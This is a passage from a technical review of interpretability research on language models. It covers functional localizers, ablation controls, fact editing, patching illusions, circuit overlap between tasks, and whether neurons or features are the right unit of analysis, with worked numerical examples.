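Jamaa and colleagues followed up with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. They again used ten stories about false beliefs and ten about false photographs. The arithmetic localizer had 100 hard problems, adding or subtracting numbers between 100 and 200, and 100 easy ones with numbers between 1 and 20.

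For each model, they averaged every unit's activation over the tokens of a prompt and ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic. They then set one of three groups to zero:

- Top: the 1% of units with the highest t-values.
- Bottom: the 1% with the lowest t-values.
- Random: 1% of all units, drawn 15 times.

The theory of mind tests used the false-belief questions from ToMi, the longer stories in OpenToM, and the conversations in FanToM, which characters join and leave. The mathematics tests used MATH and two benchmarks with images, MathVista and MMStar.

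If the localizer works, removing the top units should do more damage than removing the bottom units or random ones. It did significantly more damage than both controls on none of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones.

The researchers also removed the arithmetic units and tested the models on theory of mind. This lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. The theory-of-mind localizer was therefore worse than the arithmetic localizer at finding units that matter for theory of mind. The arithmetic contrast may select units that respond to difficulty in general, which would fit its origin in research on the multiple demand network. Or its units may matter for many kinds of tasks.

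### Why the localizers may have failed

The surprising result for the bottom units may partly reflect how Jamaa and colleagues defined them. They describe these units as the least activated or least involved, but the t-statistic is signed, so a unit with a t-value of −6 responds strongly to the contrast, with more activity in the control condition. For arithmetic, the bottom units are more active on easy problems, and a model may well need them for mathematics. A unit that responds equally to both conditions has a t-value near zero and falls in neither group. This affects the comparison between top and bottom units, but it doesn't explain why removing the top units did no more damage than removing random ones.

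The number of stories is a more serious weakness. If a unit's true activation differs between the conditions by $d$ standard deviations, and there are $n$ stimuli in each condition, its expected t-value is approximately

$$E[t] \approx d\sqrt{n/2}$$

The table applies this to a unit with a moderate preference, $d = 0.5$. The last column gives the t-value that 1% of units with no preference would exceed by chance.

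| Localizer | Stimuli per condition | Expected t-value | Exceeded by chance in 1% of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 10 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Language | 240 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

With ten stories per condition, a unit that truly prefers false-belief stories will usually rank below many units that have no preference. Brain-imaging researchers can use ten because they look for regions where many neighbouring locations respond alike, but a language model's localizer ranks each unit separately.

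The preference may also be much weaker than 0.5. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose units lie on a sheet, with neighbours encouraged to respond alike. They measured selectivity as d′, the difference in mean response divided by the spread of responses, and found values of 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and 0.15 for theory of mind. If the responses are normally distributed, a d′ of 0.15 means that a random false-belief question produces more activity than a random false-photograph question only 54% of the time. The difference was still highly significant (p < 0.001) because the test covered 598 units, so statistical significance is little guide to how selective a unit is.

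The arithmetic result may be due to stimuli that are too narrow. Jamaa and colleagues note that the contrast covers only addition and subtraction, whereas the benchmarks include algebra, geometry and statistics. They suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. Small samples cannot explain the result, since the localizer had 100 problems per condition.

Jamaa and colleagues also question their choice of unit. Each unit was one number in the residual stream after a layer, so it combined contributions from every earlier attention head and MLP block. If a model represents beliefs along a direction that spans thousands of these numbers, each may change only slightly, and no selection of individual numbers would isolate the direction. They propose looking at activations inside the blocks instead.

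### More stimuli and a stricter control

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these problems in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is interpreting what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new stimuli for each of 14 conditions, based on material from brain-imaging studies. The conditions form four sets: hidden beliefs, intentions in communication, beliefs in economic games, and intentions in moral decisions.

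In the example for economic games, the target and control prompts tell the same story. Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target prompt asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control prompt asks how much money Ben will have. Using the same story removes most differences in topic and wording.

From the four sets they built eight localizers. Five compared all target stimuli with all control stimuli. The other three used a conjunction, which gives each unit its lowest t-value over all pairs of a target condition $T_j$ and a control condition $C_k$:

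$$m = \min_{j,k}\ t(T_j, C_k)$$

A unit with t-values of 6, 5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, the lowest of the three. A unit scores highly only if it distinguishes every target condition from every control condition.

Tsvilodub and colleagues removed at most 1% of units, and only units with statistically significant scores. They ranked these by the absolute value of their scores, so they could select units that Jamaa and colleagues would have put in the bottom group. Their control group was the same number of units with scores closest to zero. They ran the experiment on 20 models and used only benchmarks on which the intact model beat chance.

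Across all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics in the researchers' statistical model. These drops were 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing control units, which had no measurable preference. Both differences were credibly above zero, which the researchers call suggestive evidence for shared units. But removing the control units still did about three quarters as much damage. If the figures are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a model with 70% accuracy on theory of mind would fall to about 64.5% without the selected units and 65.9% without the control units.

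The small average advantage comes from three of the eight localizers:

| Localizer | Damage to theory of mind | Damage beyond the control |
|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Hidden beliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Hidden beliefs, conjunction | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| All four sets | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Moral intentions | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| Communication | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Beliefs and communication, conjunction | 0.14 | −0.04 |
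| Communication, conjunction | 0.08 | −0.12 |

With the conjunction version of the communication localizer, removing the control units harmed pragmatics credibly more than removing the selected units. The researchers, who had expected the communication stimuli to be particularly relevant to pragmatics, describe this localizer's failure as puzzling. Overall, the conjunctions selected many of the same units as the simpler method and produced no credible difference in damage.

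The successful localizers may have found something broader than theory of mind. Removing the economic-games units also harmed general language performance. Thirteen of the models were also tested on entity tracking, which requires remembering which box contains which object. For most localizers, including the successful ones, ablation harmed entity tracking more than it harmed theory of mind or pragmatics. A reader of a false-belief story must also remember where things are, so removing units that track objects could produce much of the effect.

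### Reliable selection and real damage

Larger stimulus sets make the selection more reliable, but reliably selected units are not always important. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the units selected for moral intentions were among those that best kept their preference on new stimuli, but removing them did no more damage than removing the control units.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) localized units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models by comparing grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For each phenomenon, they split 1,000 sentence pairs in half and ran the localizer on each half. On average, the two runs shared between 63% and 95% of their selected units, depending on the phenomenon. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy on sentences not used for localization by 7.6 points, compared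 with 1.7 for random units. But phenomena with more consistent units did not reliably lose more accuracy (correlation 0.16, not significant). Average losses also differed greatly between models, at 20.9 points in Gemma and 0.8 in DeepSeek.

The advantage over random units also depended on how they performed the ablation:

| Ablation | Loss without selected units | Loss without random units |
|---|---|---|
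| 1% of units set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 1% of units set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 5% of units set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |

The average in the second row is a single number taken over all units in the model, so it may have been a poor substitute for many of them. Still, a researcher who ran only the first version would have found the selected units more than four times as damaging as random ones. In the other two versions, the ratio was below 1.4.

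A different selection rule has produced stronger results. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ranked MLP neurons by attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if a neuron took its value from another prompt. For a neuron with activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the alternative, the estimate is

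$$(a' - a)\,\frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}$$

where $LD$ is again the logit difference. The first factor is a contrast, like the numerator of the t-statistic. The second is the sensitivity of the output to the neuron, so a neuron that differs greatly between the prompts but has no influence on the answer scores zero.

Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Removing one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks from the same domain by an average of 25.9%, and on tasks from other domains by 2.5%. For social reasoning, the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%. This suggests that the weak results with localizers are not due to a complete lack of specialized units. But the selection rule may not explain the difference in results, because Han and colleagues also used larger models, different prompts and a different kind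 of unit.

### Editing facts

Removing a location tests whether the model depends on it, and editing the location tests whether someone can use it to change the model's behaviour. If a fact is stored in one layer, that layer seems the natural place to edit the fact.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) followed this reasoning in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their causal tracing method, the noise-based patching described earlier, pointed to MLP blocks in the early-middle layers. They then edited a fact by changing the second matrix of one such block. If $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix $W$ when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and $v^*$ is an output that would make the model place the tower in Rome, the simplest version of the edit is

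$$W' = W + \frac{k^\top (v^* - kW)}{k k^\top}$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives $kW' = v^*$, so the block now produces the new output for the Eiffel Tower. Inputs at right angles to $k$ give the same output as before. The actual method, ROME, adjusts the formula to protect other facts better. The edits worked well, which seemed to support the location that causal tracing had found.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits succeed more often in layers with strong causal tracing effects for a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They found essentially no relationship. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. They also tried several other versions of the editing problem, some of them designed to resemble causal tracing more closely. In one version, tracing did help to predict success,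 but which layer they had edited was a far better predictor.

This can happen because every block adds to the residual stream, so an edit can add information about Rome in a layer that never supplied the information about Paris. The answer changes as long as later layers respond to the addition. The result left open whether causal tracing had found the wrong place or editing was the wrong way to check.

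### Comparing the best edits at different locations

An edit can fail at the right location because the researcher chose a poor edit. It can also succeed at the wrong location because a sufficiently good edit would work almost anywhere. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, therefore argue that researchers should compare the best possible edit at each location. If $B(L, e)$ measures how well edit $e$ at location $L$ produces the intended behaviour, the relevant quantity is

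$$\max_e B(L, e) - \max_e B(R, e)$$

where $R$ is a random location of the same size. A successful edit at $L$ shows only that the first term is large.

To find the best edits at a chosen location, Wang and Veitch adapted the methods that developers use to align whole models with human preferences, but allowed changes only at that location. They applied this to truthfulness, where earlier researchers had used probes to find attention heads whose activations distinguish true from false answers, and had made a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of those heads. Wang and Veitch found that optimal edits at random heads could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit, though usually treated as good evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour, provides little or none.

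Developers can still use such edits to make a model more truthful, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited heads are the ones to watch for signs of dishonesty.

### How patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified a way in which patching itself can create the appearance of a location. Their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, concerns patches that replace only part of a component's activation, such as its value along one direction. Consider a small network like the one they use, which takes in a number $x$ and has three hidden units:

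$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, and unit 3 alone produces it. Unit 1 carries $x$ but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 has a strong connection to the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between units 1 and 2.

1. On the input 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Their value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$.
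2. On the input 5, the hidden units are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Their value along $v$ is $5/\sqrt{2}$.
3. The patch raises the value along $v$ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, which means adding (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units.
4. The patched units are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch has produced exactly the output for the other input, even though the network does not store $x$ along $v$. Unit 1 differs between the inputs, and the patch carried part of that difference into unit 2, which is never active in normal use. Ablating along $v$ would also seem to show, mistakenly, that the network stores $x$ there. Removing the component along $v$ from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0.

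Replacing all of units 1 and 2 changes the hidden units to (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so one direction within the pair appears to affect the output more than the whole pair does.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They searched for an effective direction in the MLP block of layer 8, between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers. Patching the direction they found changed the model's answers, although patching the entire block had little effect. The block's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the block's output. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of their direction, much of the effect disappeared. A direction in the residual stream that matched the known circuit did pass their checks.

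They also connected this to fact editing. Changing a weight matrix as ROME does can have nearly the same effect as patching a direction, so it too can work through a dormant pathway. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that causal tracing had not identified.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitively correct explanations can also meet it. Some of them had developed one of the main methods for finding such directions.

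The small network shows how this can happen. Unit 3 is plainly the right answer, but its direction splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

$$(0, 0, 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 1, 1)$$

The first part varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The second part affects the output but is dormant, because its value on $(x, 0, x)$ is always zero. By this description, patching unit 3 also combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Removing the disconnected part would eliminate the patch's effect, so a researcher relying on that test would reject the correct location.

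Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues observed in real models are artifacts of how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. Wu and colleagues still credit the Makelov paper with advancing the field.

The reply weakens the proposed test for illusions more than it weakens the warning. Patching $v$ and patching unit 3 both give an output of 5, so a patch's success cannot distinguish them. Comparing $v$ with the whole component can distinguish them, but only if the researcher has a good reason to treat units 1 and 2 as a separate component from unit 3. That is reasonable for an MLP block or an attention head. The boundaries are much less clear within the residual stream, where every component writes to the same space.

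### Selectivity, necessity and controllability

Contrasts, ablations and edits measure different properties, and the three units of the small network have them in different combinations.

| | Differs between inputs (selectivity) | Output changes on removal (necessity) | Output changes when set to a new value (controllability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Unit 2 | No | No | Yes |
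| Unit 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A localizer would select units 1 and 3 but could not rank them. Someone editing the network could use unit 2 or unit 3. Attribution patching would select only unit 3, because unit 1 has no influence on the output and unit 2 does not differ between the two conditions. If the network also had a unit that always equals 1 and multiplies the output, that unit would be necessary but not selective, so no contrast between values of $x$ would find it.

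The removal column is reliable here because only one unit carries $x$ to the output, so redundancy cannot hide its importance.

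## How much of the machinery for a task belongs to that task alone?

A component can pass the tests of removal and editing without being specific to the task, because the model may need it for almost everything. For example, a model without the language units failed any task put to it in words. To find out how specific a component is, researchers have to compare several tasks. They can list the components each task uses, or remove one task's components and measure performance on the others.

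### Measuring overlap

In 2023, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared two circuits in GPT-2 medium, one for the Mary and John task and one for Colored Objects, in which the model reads a list of coloured things and names the colour of one. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, the two circuits share 78% of their attention heads.

Researchers often express overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

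$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. It is stricter than a percentage of shared heads. If each circuit had 100 heads and 78 were in both, together they would contain 122 distinct heads, and the index would be 78/122 = 0.64.

The size of the circuits also affects the index. If a circuit of 10 components lies entirely inside a circuit of 40, the index is only 0.25. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If each circuit were a random fraction $f$ of the model, the expected index would be about $f/(2 - f)$, which is 0.01 for circuits of 2%, 0.05 for 10% and 0.14 for 25%. An overlap of 0.15 is therefore far above chance for circuits of 2% but close to chance for circuits of 25%.

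Merullo and colleagues took the heads common to both tasks as evidence that the model solves them with the same algorithm. This is plausible, since both tasks involve picking one item from a list. But Li and Subramani object that comparing two related tasks cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. Researchers must also compare unrelated tasks to tell these apart.

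### The specificity matrix

To test specificity, a researcher removes each task's circuit in turn and measures every task each time. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when the circuit for task $B$ is missing. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

The first term is the damage from removing the task's own circuit, and the second is the average damage from removing the other circuits. Here is a made-up matrix for three tasks, in percentage points of accuracy:

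| Loss on | Addition circuit removed | Names circuit removed | Quiz circuit removed | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60 | 54 | 62 | 60 − 58 = 2 |
| Names | 48 | 50 | 46 | 50 − 47 = 3 |
| Quiz | 40 | 44 | 41 | 41 − 42 = −1 |

The full rows show that disabling any of the three circuits causes about the same loss on a given task. A researcher who measured only the diagonal would miss this, because they would see only the losses of 60, 50 and 41 points and might conclude that each circuit carries out its task.

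The gap compares numbers within a row because tasks differ in how easily they break. In the first column, removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and the other two tasks' scores by an average of 44, an apparent difference of 16. Most of that difference arises because addition drops more than the other tasks whichever circuit is removed. Comparing within a row avoids this problem, but it can still mislead if one circuit is much larger than another.

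### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani filled in this matrix for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each task they built a circuit from 1,000 prompts:

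1. They paired each prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as another sum or the same question with its options reordered.
2. They scored every component and kept the top 10% as the circuit for that prompt.
3. They put a component in the task's circuit if it appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts.

For the scores they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This refines attribution patching, which measures the output's sensitivity to a component at a single point. That sensitivity can be close to zero even for an important component, so EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two prompts:

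$$(a' - a)^\top \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations on the original and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. Li and Subramani repeated the procedure with a second method, relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the sensitivity by different rules. They also ran it on single MLP neurons instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. Each model has at most 1,188 heads and blocks in total, but at least 229,376 neurons.

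They then set each circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts per task. The second row of the table gives the extra loss compared with removing equally many random units of the same types.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
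| Extra loss over random units, as a share of intact accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits found with EAP-IG contain the same components from prompt to prompt, and the model needs them (first two rows), but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The gap between the two is slightly larger with RelP, but only because of the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models it lies between −1.0 and 1.1. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gives similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

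Part of the explanation is that an MLP block is a very large unit, containing 9,216 neurons in Gemma 2 2B. The model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% of these heads and blocks is 24 units, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85. A ranking that fills up with MLP blocks therefore cannot produce a specific circuit in this model. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more attention heads and overlap much less, yet their average gaps under EAP-IG are still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

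The neuron circuits have the opposite strengths. They are specific to the task, as Han and colleagues found earlier for small sets of neurons in larger models. However, the neurons that recur across prompts make up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Removing these neurons eliminates about half the model's accuracy beyond the loss from removing random neurons, but most of the neurons with high scores on a given prompt are not in the task's circuit.

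The Mary and John task is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason in Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features, which are directions chosen from the many it has learned. The task's circuit contained 256 recurring features. Removing them left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of features for each prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. A circuit of recurring units can therefore omit the units that produce the answer.

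The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. A list of components found with one method is therefore weak evidence about which components are characteristic of a task.

### Separating the shared parts from the exclusive parts

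Two overlapping circuits may still each have components of their own that do the task-specific work. To test this, Li and Subramani divided each pair of component circuits into the components in both, those only in the first, and those only in the second, and removed each group separately. For this test they used a stricter definition, under which a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit.

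Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For Boolean logic, the Mary and John task and the questions about colours, the exclusive components also mattered little to their own task. Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant parts that cannot support the task by themselves.

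For addition, however, removing the exclusive components cut the model's accuracy by 95% on that task and by 25% on the others. Some tasks may therefore have their own components even at this coarse level, and an average over six tasks can hide that.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One of the heads puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another, in layer 15, attends to the relevant part of the prompt in several tasks. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in the Mary and John task. A researcher who had studied only the Mary and John task could easily have described this head as a head for names.

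Li and Subramani consider the possibility that such reuse helps models generalize, since a head that retrieves whatever the question concerns can be useful for many new tasks. On this view, the shared components are worth studying for what they do across tasks, but it is a mistake to present them as the mechanism of one task. The experiments covered models of up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers, so the balance between shared and exclusive components may differ in larger models or longer tasks.

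### The same components with different connections

A circuit can also be a set of connections. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits of this kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether models separate formal language skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Much research suggests that in the human brain, a language network handles the formal skills and other regions handle the functional ones.

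Their five formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and pluralizing invented words. The functional tasks included the Mary and John task, Colored Objects and naming a country's capital. For each task, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest set of connections that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from corrupted prompts.

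The median Jaccard index between tasks was 0.11. The average circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of the connections, so this overlap is about ten times what would be expected by chance. Pairs of formal tasks overlapped only slightly more (0.15) than pairs of one formal and one functional task (0.11), which gives little support for a unified language network. Closely related tasks overlapped more. The Mary and John task, Colored Objects and a task about tracking objects in boxes averaged 0.27, in line with the earlier finding by Merullo and colleagues.

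These figures seem to conflict with the 0.56 from Li and Subramani, although both teams used EAP-IG. The choice of unit is one reason they can differ. Suppose two tasks both use components A, B, C and D, connected as follows:

| | Connections |
|---|---|
| Task 1 | A→B, B→C, C→D |
| Task 2 | A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D |

The tasks use the same components, giving a Jaccard index of 1, but share only two of the five connections, giving an index of 0.4. Hanna and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. This "MLP backbone", as the researchers call it, runs through the whole depth of the model, so it cannot consist only of early layers that prepare the input. Excluding it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so pairs of tasks also share connections that some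 other tasks do not use.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit can perform another task. They ran the model on task $B$ with only the circuit for task $A$ intact and measured how much of the normal performance remained:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's performance, $m_C$ its performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ its performance on corrupted input. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between the groups. All these values are low, but when the researchers statistically grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks still grouped together, whether they used connections, components or neurons.

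Overlap and performance can give different results because some components matter more than others. If a task depends on a chain of 20 connections, a circuit with 19 of them has an overlap of 0.95 but may not perform the task at all. Another circuit might contain only the few most important connections and perform fairly well despite its low overlap. Hanna and colleagues regard both measures as valid, but their results support a division between formal and functional skills only when they measure performance.

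### Does a task have one circuit?

Low overlap between two tasks' circuits suggests different mechanisms only if repeated searches for the same task's circuit would give high overlap. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

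They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. A researcher could have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Further tests gave no reliable evidence for that conclusion. Connections found in only one band also helped with copying in other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits that did the same job. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization.

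Redundant connections can produce this result. Suppose either of two connections is enough to carry the word to be copied. The algorithm deletes whichever one it tests first, because removing it causes no loss, and must then keep the other. Two searches that test them in different orders therefore return circuits with no overlap at this point, although the model has not changed. A small difference in the prompts can also change which connection the algorithm keeps.

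The tests might have been too weak to find real specialization, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to answer from memory. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the same procedure detected differences in structure and function. For the copying task in Pythia, the tests could still have missed very small advantages, or specialization inside a component or at particular token positions.

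A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on which connections the researchers kept when evaluating it. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. It can therefore make poor circuits look good and hide differences between circuits.

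The connections included in a circuit depend on the search algorithm as well as on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in models larger than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of connections recovered only 2–15%. EAP-IG scores each connection separately, so the top-scoring connections may not form a complete path from input to output. This does not invalidate the comparisons by Hanna and colleagues, who made each circuit large enough to reach 85% of normal performance.

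### Superposition and the choice of unit

Two tasks can share a neuron and still keep their information apart. Suppose task A needs a quantity $a$, task B needs a quantity $b$, and two neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b$$

Removing either neuron harms both tasks, so the tasks overlap completely when the units are neurons. An equally correct description of the network uses directions as the units. Half the sum of the two activations is exactly $a$ and half the difference is exactly $b$, so each task has its own direction and the overlap is zero.

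A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The two neurons above are polysemantic, but they represent no more features than there are neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves the term "superposition" for a network that represents more features than it has neurons, in directions that are nearly at right angles. Such a network depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

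Three features in two neurons are enough to show how this works. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If a later neuron reads the activations along $f_1$, it gets 1 when only the first feature is active and −0.5 when only the second or third is. A nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.5 error, but the reading still falls to 0.5 when the first two features are active together. Unlike in the previous example, no choice of directions in this space separates all three features completely.

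The interference is smaller in larger spaces. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$, where 0 means a right angle. A stream of that width can therefore hold far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions.

If models use superposition widely, two unrelated tasks can share a head, a block or even a neuron because each uses a different feature within it. Li and Subramani give this as one explanation for the overlap between their component circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model where they tested feature circuits, these were about as specific to a task as neuron circuits (a gap of 28.3% of intact accuracy, compared with 29.7%), although one might expect features to be the best unit for both specificity and consistency if superposition is widespread. Feature circuits were somewhat more consistent across a task's prompts,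 with 17.3% of a prompt's circuit recurring on average, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits. Most of that improvement came from addition.

Tasks tend to share less of a model's machinery when researchers divide the model into smaller units. Every task shares everything if the whole model counts as one unit, but with small enough units, even two prompts for the same task may use largely different ones. A claim that some fraction of the machinery belongs to one task therefore has no meaning until the researcher has stated the unit. Smaller units that make circuits more specific can also make them less useful as descriptions of the task.

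### The case for neurons as the unit

Some researchers now think the field overestimated superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90% of the halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood.

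Cammarata suggests that many apparently mixed neurons grow outwards from one meaning during training. A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were arbitrary. Cammarata also reexamined an early example of superposition in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and found that no later neuron uses the combination. The percentages are preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

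Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took more direct measurements in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model to zero on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, so researchers may not need to train a second network to get small circuits.

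Sparse circuits can still contain many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. A larger model can therefore look simpler by percentage even though it has more neurons to examine.

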